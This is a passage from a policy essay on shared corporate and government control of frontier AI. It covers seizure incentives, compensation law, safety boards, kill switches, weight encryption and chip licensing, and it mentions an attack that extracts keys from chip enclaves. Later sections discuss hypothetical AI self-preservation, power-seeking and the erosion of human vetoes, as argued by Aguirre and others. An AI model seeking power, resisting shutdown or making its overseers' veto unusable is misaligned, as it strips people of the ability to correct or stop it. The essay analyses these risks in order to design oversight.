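Few of the arrangements in earlier sections would meet the test. OpenAI, Anthropic and U.S. Steel began as private companies, and a small government stake or one government-appointed director would not make them part of the government. The Sanders bill would give the public half the votes, which is not a majority. Comsat met the first two conditions, but the president appointed only three of its 15 directors. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that Fannie Mae, even under government control, was not part of the government for constitutional purposes because the control was not permanent.

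If Congress merged the AI developers into a new company and gave the president permanent power to choose five of its nine directors, the Constitution would probably bind the company, but it probably wouldn't if the president could choose only four. Congress could remove the doubt by writing free-speech and due-process duties into the company's founding law. Such duties would be wise for any company whose AI answered most of the public's questions.

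Constitutional limits still apply to officials even when they do not apply to the company. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that a regulator may not coerce private businesses into punishing a group for its views. The rule helps only those who find out about the pressure and can prove it, and a company that shares profits with the government has little reason to complain.

### Safety features for a mixed project

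Hastings-Woodhouse designed her seven safety features for a project under direct government control. They cover reporting, pauses, a safety board, audits, intelligence on rival countries, ways to verify compliance with treaties, and limits on AI that does AI research. Most could work under joint control, but several would need to be run by a different institution or backed by law.

The power to pause is the easiest to carry over to a mixed project. Any engineer who feared an immediate danger could ask a duty officer to stop a training run. The officer would have no contact with the model, so the model could not talk the officer out of stopping the run. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Either partner should be able to order a pause, and both should have to agree before work resumes. The contract would also have to forbid the company from punishing the engineer who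 asked for the pause.

Creating her safety board would require an act of Congress. The board of technical experts would vote before training began, after the main stage of training, before staff used the model, and whenever the model received new permissions. Approval would require more than a simple majority. She based the proposal partly on the board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites, which has up to five members, no more than three from one party. That board can only make recommendations, whereas hers could refuse permission. Such a board would suit a mixed project well because it could be independent of both company directors, who answer to shareholders, and officials, who answer to the president.

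Inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies, can also demand documents from contractors. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the AI project, like the one that examined American spending in Afghanistan. But Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, so a mixed project should not rely on them alone. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would be harder for a president to silence. In 2021 it reported on another public-private project, the programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines.

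For less urgent disagreements, she recommends copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's panels, in which three experts review an employee's technical objection. A representative could present the case to keep the employee anonymous. In a mixed project, the panel should exclude anyone in the employee's chain of command in either organisation.

The intelligence unit would have to stay in government, because a company has no spies and might exaggerate a foreign threat to win contracts. A national laboratory could work on treaty verification whoever owned the AI. Having several part-state companies compete would give up one advantage of a single government project. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that one project can set a single danger threshold without the risk that a less careful domestic rival will overtake it, while competing companies would need a common threshold in law.

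She does not study the concentration of power, except to ask that the project prepare for a coup attempt by its own leaders. She also proposes an alarm system based on the government's network for urgent intelligence. In its first year, that network cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Her alarm would go to the president and the project's own teams. In a jointly controlled project, the plotters might include both the president and the chief executive, so the alarm should also go to congressional leaders of both parties and a designated judge at the same time.

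## Whether the division of control would last

A company and a state would have to agree on how to share superintelligence before anyone has built it, while each still needs the other. The company has researchers who know how to train the model. The state has courts, police and intelligence services, and can cut off a data centre's electricity. Once the system exists, a state that holds the weights may be able to run and improve it without the company, or a company that controls the system may have little to fear from the state.

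Divided control faces a commitment problem, because both sides would gain from a promise that one of them will later have good reason to break. The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that such problems can cause wars, since a declining state may attack early if its rising rival cannot credibly promise to behave moderately once it is stronger. Likewise, a government that expects to lose its hold over a developer has a reason to seize the company while it still can, and a developer that expects a seizure has a reason to hide its progress or move its model weights abroad.

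People often keep inconvenient promises so that others will make deals with them later. Reputation would matter less to companies and states sharing control of a superintelligence, because whichever one took sole control might never need a partner again.

### When the state no longer needs the company

A frontier lab's best protection today is that its researchers can resign. jhallard expects this protection to shrink as labs automate their own work. Support, operations and finance jobs would go first, followed by software engineering. Nobody inside the labs knows whether the core researchers would come next or whether the last 50 employees would stay irreplaceable indefinitely.

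A government could replace the remaining executives or threaten them with personal liability. jhallard thinks the most likely long-run outcome is "nationalization by patience", in which the government waits until it can take control of a lab without breaking it. Politicians may not be that patient, since most of their incentives favour acting now.

Bostrom expects AI companies to be easier targets for seizure than defence contractors, which protect themselves by hiring former officials and putting factories in important political districts. An AGI company would employ few people for its size, might earn enormous profits, and could be blamed for mass unemployment. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, already calls for the government to confiscate the AI companies and give their owners "$20 and bus fare".

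### When the company no longer fears the state

A company could become too important for the state to threaten credibly, without breaking any law. Suppose the army, the tax office and most hospitals run on its system. The government could still order the company to switch the system off, but officials would hesitate to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this kind of dependence, in which an organisation keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to keep essential services running without it.

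The state would also be weaker without a rival supplier like the one the Pentagon had in February 2026. Inc. Russia, citing The Information, reports that Sam Altman described to OpenAI's staff a future in which self-improving AI gives one developer enough economic power to stop supplying computing to the others or, in the extreme case, to shut down their computing. Altman reportedly mentioned this for completeness, alongside two plans for international bodies. His scenario was about competing developers, but it would also leave a government with only one supplier.

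Even a very powerful company has staff, buildings and power lines on some state's territory. Police can enter its data centres and arrest its executives unless it uses its AI to stop them, which would be a coup of the kind discussed earlier. Seizure by the state seems the more immediate danger, because the state would need only the powers it already has and a model it can run. To escape state control, a company would need more capable AI or a very hesitant government, but its escape might be harder to reverse.

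### The price of a seizure

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually set the amount at the property's market value at the time of the taking. Model weights probably qualify as property, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can. But the amendment seldom stops a taking, because owners normally get money afterwards rather than a court order that prevents the seizure.

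The price alone would not stop a frightened Congress from buying OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's valuation in November 2026 and Anthropic's in June, before its stock-market offering, add up to about $2.2 trillion, nearly a third of what the federal government spends in a year. The CARES Act cost roughly as much, and Congress passed it in March 2020, two weeks after President Trump declared an emergency over Covid-19.

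Full compensation would, however, remove the financial motive for a seizure. Suppose a company is worth V and the state owns a fraction a of it. A seizure destroys a fraction d of the value, because researchers leave and customers cancel. The state pays the other owners a fraction p of what their shares were worth. It ends up with (1 − d)V − p(1 − a)V, compared with aV if it keeps the bargain, so the seizure pays only if

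(1 − a)(1 − p) > d

If the state pays full compensation (p = 1), the left side is zero and the state cannot profit. With a 5 percent stake and compensation at half of market value, the left side is 0.475, so the state would lose money on a seizure that destroyed 60 percent of the lab's value. A loss that large might occur while the lab still depends on its researchers. If automation reduced the loss to 10 percent, the same seizure would be profitable unless the state had to compensate owners at about 90 percent of market value or more.

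This calculation leaves out fear. A government that is afraid of a foreign enemy, or of the lab itself, may seize the lab even at a loss. It may also be able to lower the price first. In jhallard's scenario, public threats and resignations scare off investors, and the lab can no longer afford the computing it has promised to buy. The government then rescues the lab in exchange for board seats. Because the lab accepted the rescue, its owners would struggle to show that the government had taken anything.

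Stopping a company's work can cost a government less than taking the company over. During the Second World War, the US government closed gold mines to free miners and equipment for other work, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that it owed the owners no compensation.

### Youngstown and emergencies

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) is the main protection against a president who acts alone. That April, during the Korean War, President Truman told his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no authority to do so.

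Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion, which courts still rely on, that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its will. Congress had decided in 1947 not to let presidents seize plants in labour disputes. A president who seized an AI company today would face a similar difficulty, because Congress let the requisition power in its emergency production law lapse.

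The steel companies got their mills back after eight weeks, but ordering the state to return what it seized would work less well for AI. Officials could copy the weights soon after entering the data centre, and a judge who ordered them to return the files could not be sure that no copy remained. If the system was improving quickly, eight weeks might also be long enough for the state to stop needing the company.

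*Youngstown* does not restrain Congress, which can act very quickly. During the bank panic of March 1933, it passed the Emergency Banking Act in a single day. In April, President Roosevelt used the act to make Americans hand over most of their gold for $20.67 an ounce. The government raised the official price to $35 the following January, so the former owners had received 59 percent of the new value. If the state held 5 percent of a company and paid the other owners 59 percent of what their shares were worth, then by the formula above it would profit from a seizure that destroyed less than 39 percent of the company's value.

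American law would therefore protect a developer well against an impulsive president and give it some assurance of being paid if it were seized. It would probably not prevent a seizure that both Congress and the president wanted.

### Bostrom's safeguards

In the fullest version of Bostrom's model, the host government promises not to nationalize the AGI company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell. He wants to back these promises with measures that make a seizure costly, some borrowed from oil and mining companies that work in unstable countries.

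| Safeguard | How it deters a seizure | What a determined host could do |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledges | Breaking one is embarrassing | Accept the embarrassment |
| A statute | Repeal takes a public vote | Repeal it |
| A treaty | Other governments can retaliate | Pass a later statute, which American courts would apply instead |
| Wide shareholding | Influential people would lose money | Pay them, or take only the foreigners' shares |
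| Data centres and weights abroad | The host captures only part of the company | Use its own copy and press executives to surrender the rest |
| Foreign kill switches | Other countries can halt the host's data centres | Disable the switches or replace the chips |

The history of Anglo-Persian Oil, a company over which Britain held a veto, suggests that control over something the other side needs would last longer than a legal promise. In 1933 Iran promised not to cancel the company's concession, which was to run until 1993. Iran nationalized the company's Iranian assets in 1951 anyway, and the International Court of Justice found that it had no jurisdiction. Iran then struggled to sell its oil, because foreign companies controlled most of the tankers and markets and joined a boycott. The company received a 40 percent share of a new consortium, but only after a coup that Britain and the United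 States supported.

Assets abroad would probably protect an AI company better than promises too, although model weights, unlike oil tankers, can be copied. If Washington seized the company's weights, a copy in Canada would let the company continue its business there, but Washington would still have the American copy. Chips abroad are a stronger deterrent because nobody can copy them, so a government that seized half the company's chips would get only half its computing power.

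Wide shareholding protects investors' money better than it protects the company's independence, since shareholders might welcome a generous buyout offer from the state. It also gives foreign shareholders the least protection when relations between their country and the company's home state are at their worst. During the Second World War, the United States seized enemy owners' shares in American companies.

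Bostrom's kill switches would give several countries a say without letting any one of them stop the project. Each of M countries would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the American data centres, which would keep running as long as at least N messages arrived. With nine countries and N = 4, six would have to withhold their messages to stop the project. With N = 7, three would be enough. The switches are useless if the host's engineers can remove them, so the chips themselves would have to enforce the shutdown.

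### Locks on weights and chips

MacAskill's idea of splitting the key to encrypted weights among several countries could also work between a company and a state. The company, the government and a court could each hold a piece, and unlocking the model could require any two of them, using mathematics that dates from 1979. The weights are vulnerable while the model runs, because the chips must decrypt them. Some chips, including recent ones from Nvidia, have a protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. But in October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, and then used those keys to undermine Nvidia's protection as well. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a host government would have.

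Another lock would control computing power instead of model weights. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes chips that would perform only a set amount of computation before needing a new licence signed by a "governor". A chip could require signatures from N of M governors. Suppose the company, the US government and an allied government must all sign, and each licence covers 10^25 operations. A training run of 10^27 operations would need 100 licences, or one a day if it lasted 100 days. Any partner could then stop the run within a day by declining to sign.

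These locks are at different stages of development. Split keys and multiple signatures are routine in banking and cryptocurrency. Protected areas are on sale but can fail against someone with physical access to the machine, as TEE.fail showed. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software to check where its chips are. Licences that several parties must sign for a training run are still mostly a design, and no frontier developer is publicly known to work under them. Aguirre thinks updates could add some of these functions to existing chips, but that robust versions need new hardware. Belfield's proposed agreement on chips likewise leaves on-chip features to the third of its four phases.

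A company and a state that made an agreement now could not rely on such locks, because their existing chips were not designed to support them. Even good locks would mainly give the other partners time to respond. A host that could not break the locks would have to obtain a comparable number of unlocked chips, which could take years. Meanwhile, the other partners could negotiate, sue or ask their own governments for help.

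### Whom the system would obey

A superintelligence could settle a dispute between its owners by following one of them and ignoring the other, so its instructions would matter as much as the owners' contract.

| The system obeys | When company and state disagree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company | It follows the company, even against a lawful order | The state depends on the executives' goodwill |
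| The state | It follows officials | The company cannot refuse a reckless or illegal order |
| Both | It does only what both have approved | Someone must decide what it does during a deadlock |
| The law | It follows whichever side the law supports | The law may be silent or disputed, and the state can change it |

Developers already publish rules of this kind. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put OpenAI's fundamental rules first, then instructions from businesses that build on the model, then instructions from users. They also tell the model to comply with the law. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar ranking but tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Neither document gives governments a rank of their own, so an army that uses the model ranks as a customer.

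Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should also withdraw its help if someone steals its weights. It is hard to say what Claude should do after a seizure authorised by Congress, which would be neither theft nor an ordinary change of management.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents should refuse to break the law even for the people they work for (last row of the table). Like Davidson and colleagues, they worry especially about governments that replace soldiers and officials with obedient AI. Under joint control, a law-following system would not help the president or the chief executive illegally take the other's share of control.

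The system would still have to work out what the law is. Two federal courts reached different conclusions about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic within a month of each other. A law-following model could have obeyed each ruling within its scope, but before the rulings it would have had to guess what the law required. It would also switch from siding with the company to siding with the government if Congress made a seizure lawful.

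A workable arrangement might require the system to obey the law and to get approval from both the company and the state for a short list of dangerous actions. If the two deadlocked, the system would continue essential services but start nothing new until a court had decided.

A partner who could retrain the model alone could remove any of these instructions. In jhallard's scenario, the government obtains a model that refuses certain military and surveillance tasks and then forces the lab to train the refusals out. If using the system requires two approvals, changing the system should therefore require two as well.

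### A system that obeys neither

Aguirre argues that a superintelligence would not obey anyone. Developers can train a model to act as if it cares about people's aims, but they have no way to ensure that it actually cares. A capable system also has a reason to gain power and avoid being shut down, whatever its goal, because both help it achieve that goal. Even a well-meaning superintelligence would be too fast and complex for people to direct. Aguirre compares a person in charge of one to a fern trying to control General Motors. If he is right, a company and a state could not control a superintelligence together any more than either could alone.

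Aguirre supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems which says, roughly, that a controller needs as many possible responses as the system has ways to vary. He writes that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", though he concedes in a note that experts have checked these results less thoroughly than ordinary mathematics. The principle also seems to prove less than he wants. A thermostat controls only the temperature of a room, so it does not need to track every molecule. People might similarly control a few facts about a superintelligence, such as whether it is running.

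A superintelligent system might not let the company and the state keep their shared control. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that any goal-directed AI would benefit if people became less likely to use their power to stop it, even if it treated them well. At the extreme, people would keep a veto that they could never use in practice, and splitting it between a company and a state would not make it usable again.

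To avoid this, the system would have to accept correction from people much less capable than itself. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) likens this to a constitutional limit, under which the stronger party accepts that others can narrow or withdraw its mandate. Nobody has shown how to build a superintelligence that reliably accepts such a limit.

Aguirre therefore concludes that nobody should build superintelligence. He proposes an international ban on training runs above 10^27 operations and on systems that perform more than 10^20 operations a second. Barnett and Scher want countries to build an "off switch" first, meaning the legal and technical means to halt frontier AI everywhere, and think a halt might have to last decades. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari also called for a ban on superintelligence after Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people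 could lose control of self-improving AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

Nielsen (2025) objects on different grounds in *ASI existential risk*. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give people, including the power to create dangerous technologies, whether or not the system escapes control. Joint control offers more protection against this danger, since one partner may refuse a use that the other would allow, but it would not help once the knowledge had spread to people outside the arrangement.

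The main reply to Aguirre is that people still decide whether to build the system and how long to test its predecessors. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) argues that AI improving itself without human oversight is more a choice than an inevitability. Aguirre partly agrees, writing that people could still stop AGI from developing into superintelligence, especially if it were relatively centralised and its controllers felt no pressure to race each other. His ban would also need institutions to enforce it, and requiring several governors to license chips is itself a form of shared control.

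Barnett and Scher are less hopeful. They count the ability to impose safeguards centrally as an advantage of a national project, but still rate the risk of loss of control as high. Requiring both partners to approve each training run would also do little if both feared losing to China, because both would probably approve.
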